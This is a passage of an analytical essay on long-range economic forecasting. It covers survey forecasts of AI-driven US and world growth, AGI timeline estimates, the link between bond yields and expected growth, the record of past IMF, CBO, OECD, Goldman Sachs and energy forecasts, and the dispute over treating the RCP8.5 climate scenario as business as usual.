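The AI experts were hardly more bullish than the economists. They gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, against the economists' 61%.

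Respondents then forecast average US growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They gave an unconditional forecast, which took everything into account, and a conditional forecast for each scenario. The table shows the medians, with 80% intervals in brackets where Karger and colleagues give them.

| US growth, % a year | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
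|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 (1.0–4.0) | 3.3 (1.2–5.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 (2.0–6.0) | 2.5 | 4.0 (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 (2.5–7.1) |

Economists as a group expect faster growth than in the official US projections. If US growth stays at 2.5%, GDP in 2040 will be 1.45 times its 2025 level, compared with about 1.32 times in those projections. In the economists' rapid scenario, it would be about 1.64 times. Growth of 3.5% would be high for a modern rich country but below the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. No group's median forecast was close to 30%.

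These numbers are low for a world in which AI surpasses people at most tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, lists the economists' reasons in its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They expected AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers had. They also expected shortages of power and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and less immigration to slow growth. Some thought very capable AI might even reduce growth by causing social unrest or leading many people to stop working.

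The economists expected AI adoption to be slow. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 10% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected only 24% in 2030, rising to 62% by 2050, when productivity per worker would be growing by 4% a year. But they also expected only 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in that scenario, down from almost 63% in 2025, which is partly why they forecast total growth below 4%.

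The 20% of respondents with the highest forecasts for 2030 thought AI would bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all these obstacles.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a later survey, from June and July 2026, that extended the question to the rest of the world. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects growth in 2050 to be 5% in advanced economies and close to 6% in emerging and developing ones. This would be a larger increase for advanced economies, whose growth has recently averaged 2%, than for emerging and developing ones, which grew by 4.4% in 2025. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close poorer countries' usual route out of poverty.

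Advanced economies produce roughly 40% of GWP at PPP, so these medians imply world growth of about 5.6% in 2050. If growth rises steadily to that level from 3.5% in 2025, GWP in 2040 will be about 1.8 times its 2025 level. Constant growth of 4% a year would produce about the same increase, even though the forecasts assume rapid AI progress. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in advanced economies would be at least 10% in 2050.

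### Two ways to combine uncertain forecasts

The economists' intervals in the table describe a typical forecaster's uncertainty. Karger and colleagues took the median of everyone's 10th percentiles and the median of everyone's 90th percentiles, which leaves out most of the disagreement between forecasters. If one economist expects growth of 1% to 3% and another expects 5% to 7%, this method gives 3% to 5%, a range both consider unlikely.

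A pooled distribution reflects the disagreement between economists, because it is built by picking an economist at random and then drawing an outcome from that economist's forecast. In the example, it would run from about 1% to 7%. In the real survey, the pooled 80% interval for 2025–2029 is 0.7% to 4.6%, compared with 1.0% to 4.0% for the typical economist. With rapid AI progress, the top of the pooled interval is 6.4% in 2025–2029 and 8.4% in 2045–2049, compared with 5.5% and 7.0% for the typical economist.

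The same choice affects the world forecasts. Christensen averaged the first 11 economists' percentiles and got a standard deviation of 1.15 points. Pooling the curves fitted to their answers would have given about 1.6.

Karger and colleagues prefer the typical forecaster's interval for their main results. If each expert's intervals are already about the right width, pooling them makes the combined interval too wide. But a planner who doesn't know which expert to believe should at least look at the pooled range. In the rapid AI scenario, pooling extends the range mostly at the upper end.

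### What the economists disagree about

Economists could disagree about 2030 because they have different expectations of how AI will develop or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Cunningham, in research that Karger and colleagues cite, concluded that economists disagreed mainly about how AI will develop. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the economists' pooled forecasts into four parts.

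| Source of variance in forecasts of US growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

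Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from uncertainty. The part that comes from disagreement is nearly all about how a given level of AI would affect the economy.

Economists disagree about AI despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. These differences hardly affect their growth forecasts, because the median economist expects growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Someone who raised the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would expect only about a third of a percentage point more growth. Disagreement about the scenarios would affect growth forecasts far more in a sample that included people who expect 30% growth from rapid AI.

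The scenarios were also broad, so two economists could imagine quite different AI under the "rapid" label, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because the written explanations described broadly similar AI. They also suspect that the survey's charts of past growth may have pulled forecasts towards the historical average.

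### The scenarios for 2030 and the AI of 2026

By December 2026 AI had reached most of the slow scenario's milestones for mental work, four years early. AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI had progressed even faster in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in 2026.

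Physical work lagged behind, with humanoid robots still mostly in trials and a long way from working in any home. The survey asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose as the best overall fit, so a panel that gave robots a lot of weight could still choose "slow" in 2030. Forecasts of what a panel will decide are also easy to misread. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction after readers found an error in how it framed such a question.

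Even so, the 39% probability the economists gave the slow scenario now looks much too high. For that scenario to occur, AI would have to almost stop improving at mental work, or robotics would have to advance so slowly that overall progress was judged slow. The 14% for rapid progress looks too low, though there is no precise way to correct it. If, for example, the probabilities were 10% slow, 50% moderate and 40% rapid, the economists' median forecast for each scenario would raise expected US growth from about 2.5% to 2.8% a year. If that difference lasted until 2040, US GDP would be about 5% larger.

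Economists could therefore have been badly wrong about AI and still be nearly right about growth. That has been the case so far, with US growth at about 2.4% in 2026. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared their results with those of a separate panel from February 2026, which gave rapid AI progress a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts. It is still too early to tell whether very capable AI will have as little effect on growth as economists expect.

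### When AI might match human experts

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI, which it defined as AI on sale to the public that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it did, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

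Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. But the same experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Either they think AI can transform society well before it beats professionals at everything, or some of them didn't compare their two answers.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2040*, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously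 wrong'* (2026).

Lifland and colleagues relied most on METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the combined test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed, which implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

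Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given this less than a 4% chance. After the report appeared, Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending the new trend. Most put the arrival of the automated researcher in 2027, but one that extrapolated how much AI speeds up staff put it in mid-2028.

The case for 2027 depends heavily on a single METR estimate. The 80% share is a guess, and the public report omits some of the evidence that extra computing power couldn't explain the acceleration. The forecasters have also changed direction before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that several of them moved their dates later during 2025 and that two then moved them earlier in 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65%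 of the pace in their earlier scenario, and they later raised that figure to 75%. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The disagreement with the panel is partly about definitions. An automated researcher that works inside one company could exist years before a product that outperforms professionals in every office job. The panel also answered before METR's report and before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem, so its members might give earlier dates now. But these differences are too small to explain a two-decade gap. People who study AI timelines full time may know more about the subject, but they may also have chosen it because they already expected fast progress.

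If the panel is right, a 2040 without superintelligence is quite likely and needs no special explanation. If the AI Futures Project is right, it would most plausibly happen because governments or companies chose to hold AI back, as in *AI 2040*.

### Interest rates and expected growth

Investors also have views about growth, and they lose money if they are wrong. Their views should affect long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will be worth less to them later, and they may borrow against their future income. Interest rates then have to rise to attract savings.

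Economists express this with the Ramsey formula. Write *r* for the real interest rate, *ρ* for people's impatience, *η* for how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer, and *g* for yearly growth in consumption per person:

*r* = *ρ* + *η* × *g*

If *ρ* is 1% and *η* is 1, growth of 1.5% gives an interest rate of 2.5%, and growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. If *η* is 2, the rates are 4% and 61%. *Discounting Disentangled* asked experts about each term separately, and let them depart from the formula when recommending a discount rate. Climate economists use the same link between growth and interest rates, and Rennert, Prest and colleagues (2021) chose discounting parameters consistent with their growth projections.

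The prospect of explosive growth can affect bond prices even if investors aren't certain it will happen. Suppose that by 2040 consumption per person will either have grown by 1.5% a year or have risen fivefold. A bond that pays $100 in 2040 is worth much less to someone whose consumption has risen fivefold, so its price today depends on how likely investors think that rise is. The table gives the resulting yield on a 15-year bond, with *ρ* at 1%.

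| Chance of a fivefold rise by 2040 | Real yield if *η* = 1 | Real yield if *η* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 8.2% |

The size of the gain in wealth affects the yield less than its probability does. With *η* at 1, a 20% chance of infinite wealth would raise the yield by 1.5 points, not much more than the 1.1 points in the table, because someone five times as rich already gets little value from the bond. A 20% chance that everyone dies before 2040 would also add 1.5 points, because investors would not be alive to spend the money.

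### What bond yields suggest, and why economists dispute it

In 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds had real yields of roughly 2% over ten years and 2.5% over thirty. If *ρ* is 1% and *η* is 1, these yields imply expected growth of 1% to 1.5% a year per person. That fits the ordinary forecasts and would be unlikely if investors saw a large chance of explosive growth. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that low real rates showed markets did not expect transformative AI soon, whether it would make people rich or kill them. Halperin is also one of Karger's co-authors.

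Real yields also move for reasons other than expected growth. The ten-year real yield fell from about 4% in 2000 to about −1% in 2021, and expected growth can't have fallen by anything like five percentage points. Economists explain the decline partly by ageing populations that saved more and by strong demand from foreign central banks for safe assets. A rise of one point from the 2025 level could reflect a 20% chance of a fivefold rise in consumption, but it could equally reflect heavy government borrowing or AI companies competing for money to build data centres.

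The formula also uses average consumption, but the gains from AI might go mostly to shareholders. The median economist in Karger's survey expects rapid AI progress to cut labour's share of US output from 55% to 45% by 2050. Workers who fear losing their jobs have a reason to save more now, which pushes interest rates down. Uncertainty also pushes rates down, because people save more when they cannot tell whether AI will make them rich or poor.

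Finally, investors may not have thought much about explosive growth. Professional investors are usually better at pricing next year's inflation than an event with no precedent. Those who do expect explosive growth can't easily correct market prices. A fund that bets on higher interest rates in the 2030s could lose money for years, and its clients might leave before it was proved right.

Given these objections, yields can't show whether growth will be 1% or 2%, and they barely help distinguish a 5% chance of explosive growth from a 10% chance. But if most investors thought a fivefold rise by 2040 was as likely as not, yields should be about three percentage points higher than the same formula gives for ordinary growth. The other forces would have to cancel almost all of that effect to keep yields near 2%, so it is more likely that most investors don't hold that belief.

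## How earlier long-range forecasts turned out

Most ordinary projections for 2040 differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point of growth a year. The errors in older forecasts show how much to trust that agreement. Systematic evaluations of published forecasts mostly cover five years or less, so the evidence on longer horizons comes from statistical studies of growth and from individual cases.

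### The IMF's forecasts against simple rules

*An Assessment of IMF Medium-Term Forecasts of GDP Growth* (de Resende, 2014) compares growth forecasts made three to five years ahead with actual growth in most IMF member countries between 1990 and 2012. The root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was about 5 percentage points. A country that the IMF expected to grow by 4% in a given year could easily grow by 9% or shrink by 1%. The error is so large partly because it applies to a single year in a single country.

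The IMF's errors were still about 16% smaller than those from extending a linear trend and 26% smaller than those from a five-year moving average. But *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that in up to half of countries, the recent average growth rate predicted growth two to five years ahead better than the IMF did. Both results can be true, because the IMF can do better on average and still do worse in many countries. The later period, 2004–17, also includes the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis, which most forecasters did not expect.

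The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Medium-Term Forecasts* covers 180 countries from 1990 to 2011. In two-thirds to three-quarters of those countries, the IMF's growth forecasts were too high on average, by 0.14 to 0.76 percentage points a year depending on the horizon and method. This seems to have happened mainly because forecasters failed to predict crises and deep recessions.

Economists are unsure even about past trends. In 1998 the IMF estimated that US potential output was growing by 2.3% that year. By 2010 it had raised its estimate for 1998 to 4.3%, and in 2012 it lowered the figure to 3.5%. A projection that starts from today's estimated trend can therefore be wrong by a percentage point because the estimate itself is wrong.

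### The Congressional Budget Office's record

The CBO also evaluates its forecasts of average US growth over five years, a horizon closer to that of a projection for 2040. For forecasts made from 1979 to 2018, CBO (2023) reports a root mean square error of 1.1 percentage points a year, and the forecasts were too high by 0.2 points on average. An average of about 50 private forecasts did about as well, with a root mean square error of 1.0 points. The White House's forecasts did slightly worse, with an error of 1.2 points, and were too high by 0.5 points on average.

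CBO does not compare forecasts over longer periods, partly because it forecast only six years ahead until 1992. A rough way to extend its record is to treat the 15 years to 2040 as three five-year periods. If the errors in the three periods are unrelated, the typical error in average growth falls to 0.64 points (1.1 / √3), and output in 2040 is off by about 10%. If the error is the same in all three, output is off by about 17%.

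The random-walk model used earlier gave a standard deviation of 9.5% for the world economy. That looks reasonable for ordinary times, since errors for different countries partly cancel out, but it leaves little room for errors that persist from year to year. CBO seems to expect errors to persist. It gives a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of between 2.7% and 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. Its range for the two years to the end of 2026 is almost the same width. If errors in different years were unrelated, the 12-year range would be less than half as wide as the two-year range.

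### How fast growth returns to the average

Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, tested extrapolation itself on up to 142 countries from 1950 to 2010. Growth in one decade explained only 6% to 13% of the differences between countries in the next. Two decades further on, it explained almost nothing. Their results imply a simple rule for forecasting growth per person over the next decade:

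forecast = world average + 0.3 × (past growth − world average)

If the world average is 2%, history suggests that a country that has been growing by 6% a year will slow to 3.2%, which leaves 30% of the gap between its growth and the average. Plain extrapolation assumes that the whole gap will remain. The IMF's forecasts for 2014–2018 implied that about half of it would, so its economists expected less of a return to the average than history suggested.

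Pritchett and Summers also allowed for poorer countries growing faster, and predicted growth per person of 5.0% a year in China and 4.2% in India from 2013 to 2023. Extending the growth rates of 2000–2010 gave 9.7% and 6.0%. The actual rates were about 5.6% and 5%, so their predictions were much closer for China and slightly closer for India.

The steady growth of the United States seems to conflict with this, as does Denmark's. Extending Denmark's growth of 1890–1916 would have predicted its income per person in 2010 to within about 1.3%. But Denmark had been growing at 1.9% a year, close to the world average of later decades, so extrapolation and a return to the average gave the same answer. Such examples are also easy to choose in hindsight. A forecaster could just as reasonably have chosen Argentina, which in 1890 was about as rich as France or Germany.

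The rule is less useful for the world as a whole, which belongs to no larger group whose average its growth could return to. It is mainly a reason not to assume that a boom in a few large countries will keep lifting world growth. Pritchett and Summers calculated that world output would grow by 3.5% a year from 2013 to 2023 if China and India kept up their pace and the rest of the world grew by 2%, but by only 2.5% if China and India slowed as countries usually do. Actual growth was about 2.8% a year.

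### The OECD's 2012 projection

The OECD's *Looking to 2060* (2012) projected growth for 42 countries that produce most of the world's output. The table compares its projections with growth before and since. The last column is approximate.

| Growth in total output, % a year | 1995–2011 (plain extrapolation) | OECD projection, 2011–2030 | Actual, 2011–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
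| United States | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| China | 10.0 | 6.6 | 6 |
| India | 7.5 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Russia | 5.1 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Brazil | 3.3 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Mexico | 2.6 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| South Africa | 3.4 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Turkey | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5 |

Plain extrapolation would have predicted world output slightly better than the OECD's projection did. By 2025, output was about 6% below the level implied by the OECD's projected average growth rate, and 3% to 4% below the extrapolated level. The actual world figure covers more countries than the projection, but this probably makes little difference. The OECD's *Global Long-Run Economic Scenarios* (2025) puts trend growth in a similar group of countries at about 3% since the pandemic.

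The OECD did much better than extrapolation where it expected growth to slow, as in China and Russia. It did worse in Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, where it expected growth to speed up. It also expected growth to speed up in Turkey, and there it did. The projection assumed that governments would gradually improve their policies and that the 2008 crisis would have "no permanent effects on trend growth rates". The OECD called the resulting outlook relatively benign.

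Today's baseline also includes a recovery from fading momentum that has not happened yet. The 2012 projection is a reason to doubt this recovery more than the projected slowdown in China.

### Goldman Sachs and the BRICs

In 2003 the bank Goldman Sachs published *Dreaming With BRICs*, which projected the economies of Brazil, Russia, India and China to 2050. The table rounds each growth rate to the nearest half point.

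| Growth in total output, % a year | 1993–2003 (plain extrapolation) | Goldman Sachs projection, 2005–2025 | Actual, 2005–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Russia | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| India | 6 | 6 | 6.5 |
| China | 9.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

Extrapolation would have missed by 1.1 points on average, while Goldman Sachs missed by 1.6. Extrapolation did better for Russia by luck, because the decade to 2003 combined the collapse after communism with a strong recovery, and nobody had a good reason to expect the average of the two to continue.

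Goldman Sachs was much closer on the combined size of the four economies. It projected about $17.3 trillion for 2025 at 2003 prices, and the actual figure was about $17 trillion. China's economy was more than a tenth larger than projected, while the other three together were about a quarter smaller. Changes in exchange rates also affected the total, so part of this success was accidental. But errors for different countries often cancel out, which is one reason to trust a projection of GWP more than a ranking of countries.

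### Solar power

Energy agencies made a much larger error in the opposite direction. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, the IEA's main scenario projected 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. By the end of 2025 it had well over 2,000 GW, more than ten times what the scenario implied for that year.

Extrapolation would have been more accurate than the IEA's scenario if the forecaster had extended the percentage growth rate, but not if they had extended the yearly increase in gigawatts. Capacity grew by roughly 8 GW in 2009, and adding that amount every year would have brought it to only about 150 GW in 2025, even less than in the IEA's scenario. Capacity had been growing by about 44% a year since 2004, and at that rate it would have reached almost 8,000 GW in 2025. That is about three times too high, but still a far smaller proportional error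 than the IEA's.

The IEA's scenario assumed that governments would adopt no new policies, so part of its error came from deliberately leaving out subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere. This doesn't fully excuse the error, because the subsidies also made panels cheaper by expanding production, and later scenarios kept underestimating solar power after the pattern was clear.

Solar power was a small industry whose costs fell as it grew, and AI is now in a similar position. A forecaster who is good at predicting GDP, which averages thousands of mostly old industries, may be poor at predicting solar power or AI.

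### Growth forecasts are usually too high

The IMF, CBO and OECD all tended to overestimate growth, and so did several other forecasters. In *Scenarios for Future Global Growth to 2050*, Kenny and Gehan (2023) checked scenarios that the oil company Shell published in 1992. In Shell's gloomy scenario, income per person in rich countries doubled between 1990 and 2020, but it actually rose by 45%. Income per person in poorer countries rose by 130% between 1995 and 2020, which was better than the scenario's doubling over 30 years. Kenny and Gehan also cite a study of ten-year forecasts that economists made in 2006, which were much too high.

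There are exceptions. The Australian Treasury collected several projections that ended in 2025. In 2008 the economist Ross Garnaut expected the world economy to grow by 4.4% a year from 2015 to 2025, and in 2011 the Conference Board, an American business research group, expected 2.7% a year from 2017 to 2025. Actual growth was about 3.1% a year in both periods, lower than Garnaut expected and higher than the Conference Board did. The Conference Board also expected China to grow by only 3.5% a year, but China grew by more than 5%.

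A forecast of the most likely path usually leaves out wars, pandemics and financial crises, because each is unlikely in any given year. But at least one is quite likely over 15 years, so average growth will tend to fall below that path even if the forecaster isn't biased towards optimism.

The overestimates are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the 2008 crisis and the pandemic affected nearly all of the recent forecasts. Ten forecasts that were too high may reflect only two pieces of bad luck. Forecasters have also lowered their projections. The OECD's baseline for 2025–2040 has average growth of 2.6% a year, more than a percentage point below its 2012 figure for 2011–2030. Cutting the new projection by the error in the old one would partly repeat a correction the OECD has already made. A smaller cut of 0.2 or 0.3 points a year seems reasonable, and would lower GWP in 2040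 from 1.47 times its 2025 level to between 1.41 and 1.43 times.

### AI has often beaten forecasts of its abilities

Recent forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too cautious. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected the best system to solve about 13% by June 2022, but it solved 50%. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. It reached that level in July 2025. The panel's forecast that AI would help with a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 was 14 years too late.

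These examples are weighted towards mathematics, where computers can mark the answers and AI companies can train on large numbers of problems. Steinhardt's forecasters were too optimistic about another test, which measured how well AI recognises images altered to fool it. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 was slower than in their scenario.

Forecasts of when new technology would come into practical use have often been too early. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2016 Ford planned to have cars without steering wheels carrying passengers by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing the technology.

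Forecasts of AI progress that are too slow do not cancel out growth forecasts that are too high in a forecast for 2040, because the two errors concern different questions. Past growth forecasts give us some evidence about ordinary growth, but we need the record of AI forecasts to help us judge whether growth will stay ordinary.

### What a good record says about breaks

Forecasts of ordinary growth will look accurate until the first break in the trend. Since 1820 there have been 13 complete 15-year periods, and world growth did not reach 30% a year in any of them. If the chance of growth that fast had been 5% in each period, the probability of seeing no cases would have been 51% (0.95^13). With a chance of 10% it would have been 25%, and with a chance of 20% about 5.5%. The record is therefore evidence against a high constant chance, but it is little help in distinguishing 1% from 5%. The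 chance may also not be constant, since no machine could do most human work in any of those periods.

A base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable cases, needs a definition of a break and a period in which to count. The table uses the historical growth rates given earlier and assumes that breaks arrive at random:

chance in 15 years = 1 − e^(−15 × number of breaks / number of years)

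| What counts as a break | Cases | Period | Chance in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new growth mode | 2 (farming, industry) | 12,000 years | 0.25% |
| A new growth mode | 1 (industry) | Since 1500 | 3% |
| World growth more than doubles from one era to the next | 2 (after 1820 and after 1950) | Since 1800 | 12% |
| A world war or worldwide depression | 3 | Since 1900 | 30% |

The first two rows measure the same kind of event but differ by a factor of more than ten. The third row's period begins shortly before one of its two cases, which inflates the result, and growth after 1950 was partly a recovery from war. These figures are evidence against giving explosive growth a chance of zero or 90%, but they can't show whether 1% or 10% is the better estimate.

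Breaks in single countries are much more common. Brazil's economy grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then stagnated. Pritchett and Summers found that when growth falls in a developing country, the fall is more likely to be sudden and large than gradual. Such cases could provide a good base rate for a slump in China or India. They are less relevant to a break at the technological frontier, because countries that suddenly grow fast are usually adopting technology that others already have.

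People who predicted a break in world history also have a poor record. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal output and concluded in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Adams and the engineers who predicted infinite population in 2026 each extended a single curve and ignored what might change its course. Their failures are evidence against that method, but much weaker evidence against a forecast that explains how AI would replace workers.

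Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about AI's long-run effects mainly because they view history differently, not because they know different technical facts. For example, counting technologies instead of years gives a different base rate, since electricity, cars and computers all spread without raising frontier growth far above 2% a year for long.

Farming may be the closest precedent, because it is the one case in which machines took over most of the work in an economy. In 1800 about three-quarters of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2% do. Income growth stayed near 2% a year for most of that time. But the change took two centuries, so each generation had time to move into other work, and people were still better than machines at nearly everything else. The precedent is good evidence that slow automation is compatible with ordinary growth, but we can infer little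 from it about what would happen if AI took over a similar share of work in 15 years.

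## How planners should use a business-as-usual scenario

Pension funds, finance ministries and electricity companies have to make decisions now that depend on the size of the economy in 2040, which is hard to forecast. Most of them start from a business-as-usual scenario. They can use it as a reference for measuring the effect of a policy, as a forecast of the most likely path, or as a safe assumption, meaning one that will do little harm to a plan if it proves wrong. A scenario that works well for one purpose may work badly for another.

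### What modellers build baselines for

The OECD builds its baselines mainly for comparison with other scenarios. In *The Long View*, Guillemette and Turner (2018) first project growth assuming that governments carry out no reforms. They then rerun the model with a change such as better education, later retirement or a return to 1990 tariffs, and the gap between the two runs is the estimated effect of that change. In *Long-term scenarios*, Guillemette and Chateau use a baseline in the same way to estimate the effects of moving to low-carbon energy.

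A model's estimate of a policy's effect can be accurate even when its baseline is far off. Suppose a model puts GDP in 2040 at 150 without a reform and 153 with it, so the reform adds 2%. If productivity grows more slowly than the model assumed and GDP reaches only 130 without the reform, it would probably reach about 132.6 with it. The GDP forecast was 15% too high, but the 2% estimate still holds because the same error affected both runs.

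The method fails if the error also changes the policy's effect. Guillemette estimates that climate damage will reduce world output in 2100 by nearly 9% under a median assumption and by 36% under a high one. A faster energy transition lowers output at first and raises it later. The gains could begin as early as the mid-2040s or as late as after 2100, depending on climate damage and on how quickly the cost of cutting emissions falls. Guillemette therefore uses two business-as-usual scenarios and compares each transition with the one that has the same damage assumption.

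The modellers warn against reading baselines as forecasts. Guillemette writes that long-run scenarios "should not be treated as predictions of the future". Liu and McKibbin call long-run projections "unlikely to match observed outcomes". They think technological breakthroughs and political shocks are likely over long periods, but leave them out because nobody knows what form they will take.

A baseline can still be a reasonable central estimate. If the shocks it leaves out are about as likely to raise output as to lower it, the baseline may lie near the middle of the range of outcomes. Past forecasts suggest lowering it only slightly. Liu and McKibbin would judge a projection by the decisions people base on it rather than its accuracy. That standard is hard to apply because good decisions sometimes turn out badly. It could also excuse a baseline that had been too high for years.

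Some users need a forecast anyway. Guillemette lists actuaries and financial planners among those who need long-run projections, and an actuary can't set pension contributions without a view of what is likely. An actuary who uses the baseline for this is treating it as a forecast and needs to add a range of error.

None of these papers supports using a baseline as a safe assumption. The OECD's baseline has every government starting to stabilise its debt in 2027. This assumption does little harm when planners compare energy policies, because both model runs include it. But a finance ministry that relied on the same baseline would be assuming that it had already solved its debt problem.

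### The dispute over RCP8.5

Climate researchers have already faced this confusion. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) described a path with a large population, slow income growth, modest technical progress and no climate policy. It was the highest of four paths that climate scientists used in their models. The 8.5 is the extra energy that human activity would trap by 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

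In the RCP8.5 scenario, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, say its modellers meant it as a worst case, at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy baselines then available. Many people nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", the path the world was already on. Hausfather and colleagues blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. But Kummer (2015) quotes the pathway's creators, Riahi and colleagues, describing it as "a relatively conservative business as usual case".

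Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" made climate progress look larger than it was. On current policies, the world would warm by about 1.7°C less by 2100 than in RCP8.5. Compared with the average no-policy baseline, which had about 3.5°C of warming, the improvement is only about 0.7°C. More than half of the apparent progress came from using an extreme case as the reference. Even the 0.7°C is uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without climate policies.

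It also made the science easier to attack. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) left emissions this high out of the latest climate scenarios because they "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emission trends. President Trump responded that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. A worst case isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen, but his charge sounds reasonable to anyone who had heard for years that RCP8.5 was business as usual.

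RCP8.5 also has defenders. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) reports that actual emissions had matched the pathway to within 1%, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match for the emissions expected through mid-century under the policies of the time. The match with past emissions is weak evidence, because the pathways all started from similar levels and had had little time to diverge.

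Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*. They combined 10,000 projections of population, income and emissions, based on experts' judgements, with about 1,000 versions of a simple climate model. Only about 3 in 10,000 projections had higher emissions in 2100 than the updated version of RCP8.5. But the chance of trapping 8.5 watts per square metre by then was higher, at 0.5%, because the oceans and land might absorb less carbon than expected. That chance rises to 7% by 2150.

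Sarofim and colleagues would keep RCP8.5 for three purposes: measuring how damage grows with each degree of warming, showing what the climate might be like after 2100, and preparing for unlikely disasters. These are good reasons to keep running the scenario, but not to call it business as usual, because none of them requires it to be probable. An engineer can reasonably ask whether a sea wall would survive RCP8.5, but an economist estimating the average cost of warming shouldn't treat it as the expected path.

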